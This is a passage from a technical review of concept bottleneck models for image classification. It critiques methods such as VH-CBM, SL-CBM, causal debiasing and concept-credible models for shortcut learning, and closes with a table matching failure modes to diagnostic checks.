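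VH-CBM's results on real photographs don't necessarily show that it learned visual concepts. The seven "concepts" for skin lesions are lesion types, which are diagnoses rather than visible signs like ulcers. On CUB, 340 images are enough for nearly two per species, and all birds of a species have the same labels. VH-CBM could therefore assign the right attributes using embeddings that group birds by species, even if those embeddings don't represent tails or wings. Its CUB results with DINOv3 embeddings fit this explanation, with a concept F1 of 0.89, higher than that of the CBM trained on all the labels, and a species F1 of 0.88 against 0.69. A linear probe on the same DINOv3 embeddings did about as well on CelebA and skin lesions, so the embeddings and the labels account for some of VH-CBM's performance.

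The method assumes that images close together in the embedding share the concept. If crusts with and without ulcers lie close together, a label for one will spread to the other with high confidence, because a labelled image is nearby. The method also can't recover a distinction that the embedding lacks. Experts could reduce the first problem by choosing images to label from all four combinations of crusts and ulcers, present or absent. Even then, concepts may stay mixed. On CelebA, disentanglement was 0.40, compared with 0.75 for the CBM with all the labels.

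### Enforcing locality

Another remedy is to change the detector so that it ties each concept to a particular place in the image. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) computes a map for each concept by weighting the network's features at each position, then combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to score the concepts. Training rewards correct predictions of concepts and classes and penalises diffuse maps.

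On RIVAL-10, a set of everyday photographs with outlined attributes, SL-CBM identified 90.2% of concepts, compared with 85.7% for the best competing model. After weighting by classification accuracy, about 45% of the area it highlighted fell inside the concept's outline, against 39% for the competing model. But it scored slightly lower on intersection over union, which also penalises missing part of the concept (16.2% against 17.1%). On CUB, correcting concepts improved SL-CBM's predictions but made those of two other models worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better locality, though SL-CBM also had much higher concept accuracy, which could explain some of the difference.

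The training objective doesn't include the outlines, so nothing in it requires the "tail" map to cover the tail. A small, neat map on the head would satisfy the objective if the head predicts the label. The whole-image summary also lets the surroundings affect the score. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also reports better-placed concepts, with some small errors, but bases this on saliency maps.

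Even perfect locality would not rule out every correlated feature. It can stop a boat detector from using the water around the hull, but a crust lies on top of an ulcer, so a detector that responds to the crust is still using the correct region of the image.

### Removing context by causal assumptions

*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses cases where an unobserved factor affects both the image and the concept label. Suppose annotators mark "ulcer" more often in photographs taken with a flash because the shine looks like moist tissue. A detector trained on these labels will learn to respond to the flash. Bahadori and Heckerman use the task label as an instrument, a term from economics for a variable that is related to the concept but not to the unobserved factor.

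A simple version has two stages. The first predicts the concept from the diagnosis alone, giving, for example, an average "ulcer" value of 0.40 for malignant lesions and 0.10 for benign ones. If flash is equally common in both groups, it raises both averages but no longer distinguishes one picture from another. The second stage trains the detector to predict these averages from the pictures. The reported results are better explanations and more accurate predictions of the task label from the concepts.

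The method depends on the context being unrelated to the diagnosis. The rulers beside malignant lesions break this condition, so the two stages would keep the ruler's influence. In the simple version, every malignant lesion also gets the same target whether or not it has an ulcer, so the detector could meet that target by recognising malignancy. Higher task accuracy is then weak evidence of better concepts, because the targets were made from the task labels.

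Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, take trustworthy concepts as given and use them to protect the final answer. Suppose the right answer is *C* + *U*, where *C* is a known concept and *U* is something useful that nobody has named, and a shortcut *S* always equals *C* in the training data. Then every formula

(1 − *t*)*C* + *U* + *tS*

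fits the training data perfectly, and ordinary training may settle on *t* = 0.5. When *S* stops following *C*, the model fails. A standard CBM avoids *S* but also loses *U*.

Their preferred solution gives the model both the concepts and the image, and adds a penalty to training,

‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²),

where θ_c are the weights on known concepts and θₓ are the weights on everything else. A weight of 1 costs 1 if it is on a known concept and 2 if it is on anything else. Splitting it evenly costs about 1.2, so the model has a reason to choose *t* = 0. It will still pay for *U*, because *U* improves its predictions. An alternative trains a CBM first and then a second model on whatever error remains.

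They tested both on CUB after making the amount of noise in a photograph depend on the species' attributes.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Concepts only (CBM) | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Concepts and image, with penalty | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| CBM plus a model of its errors | 75.6 | 76.0 |

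These results depend on two assumptions: the shortcut doesn't influence the concepts, and it adds nothing once the concepts are known. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test either assumption without knowing the shortcut. When they deliberately broke the assumptions, the methods still helped except in the extreme cases. They also ran a test on chest X-rays in which they made patients' sex a shortcut for excess fluid in the lungs. Every model got worse when the correlation reversed, but the one with the penalty did consistently better than the others.

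This makes the diagnosis more robust but doesn't repair a concept. If the concept labeled "ulcer" actually detects crust, the penalty encourages the model to rely on crust. The researchers say the unnamed part *U* also needs to be examined, because it can contain shortcuts that add information. In the X-ray test, even the "known concepts" were 2,048 activations from a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, which no doctor could check by name.

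### Matching checks to failures

Exceptions with reliable labels are still necessary after any correction, because each correction can leave a concept tied to its companion. The other checks find different failures, and some need no expert labels.

| Failure | Check that can detect it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector uses a known companion, such as crust | Errors in each of the four combinations | Real cases of all four, each labelled by at least two experts |
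| The detector uses a companion nobody listed | Generated counterfactuals, or a search of clusters or learned weights | A tested generator and experts' time, or a broad list of candidate concepts |
| The detector uses the wrong part of the image | Locality measures | Outlines of the relevant parts |
| A probe's direction represents the surroundings | Alignment measures, such as accuracy on new backgrounds | Outlines and replacement backgrounds |
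| The detector and task predictor share a private code | Swap test | Several independently trained models and task labels |
| Scores contain extra information | Leakage measures | True concept labels and task labels |
| A VLM's labels are wrong | Separate counts of misses and false alarms, or the correct rule in place of the task predictor | Expert labels for some of the task's own images, or a known rule |
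| The concept was learned from unsuitable images | Discriminator between the two collections | Images from both, without concept labels |
| The detector works worse for one group | The four combinations for each group | Group membership and enough exceptions in every group |
| The explanation misstates the model's calculation | SURF | Images and access to the network's final layer |
| The expert labels are unreliable | Independent relabelling, with agreement corrected for chance | Two or more experts and a "can't tell" option |
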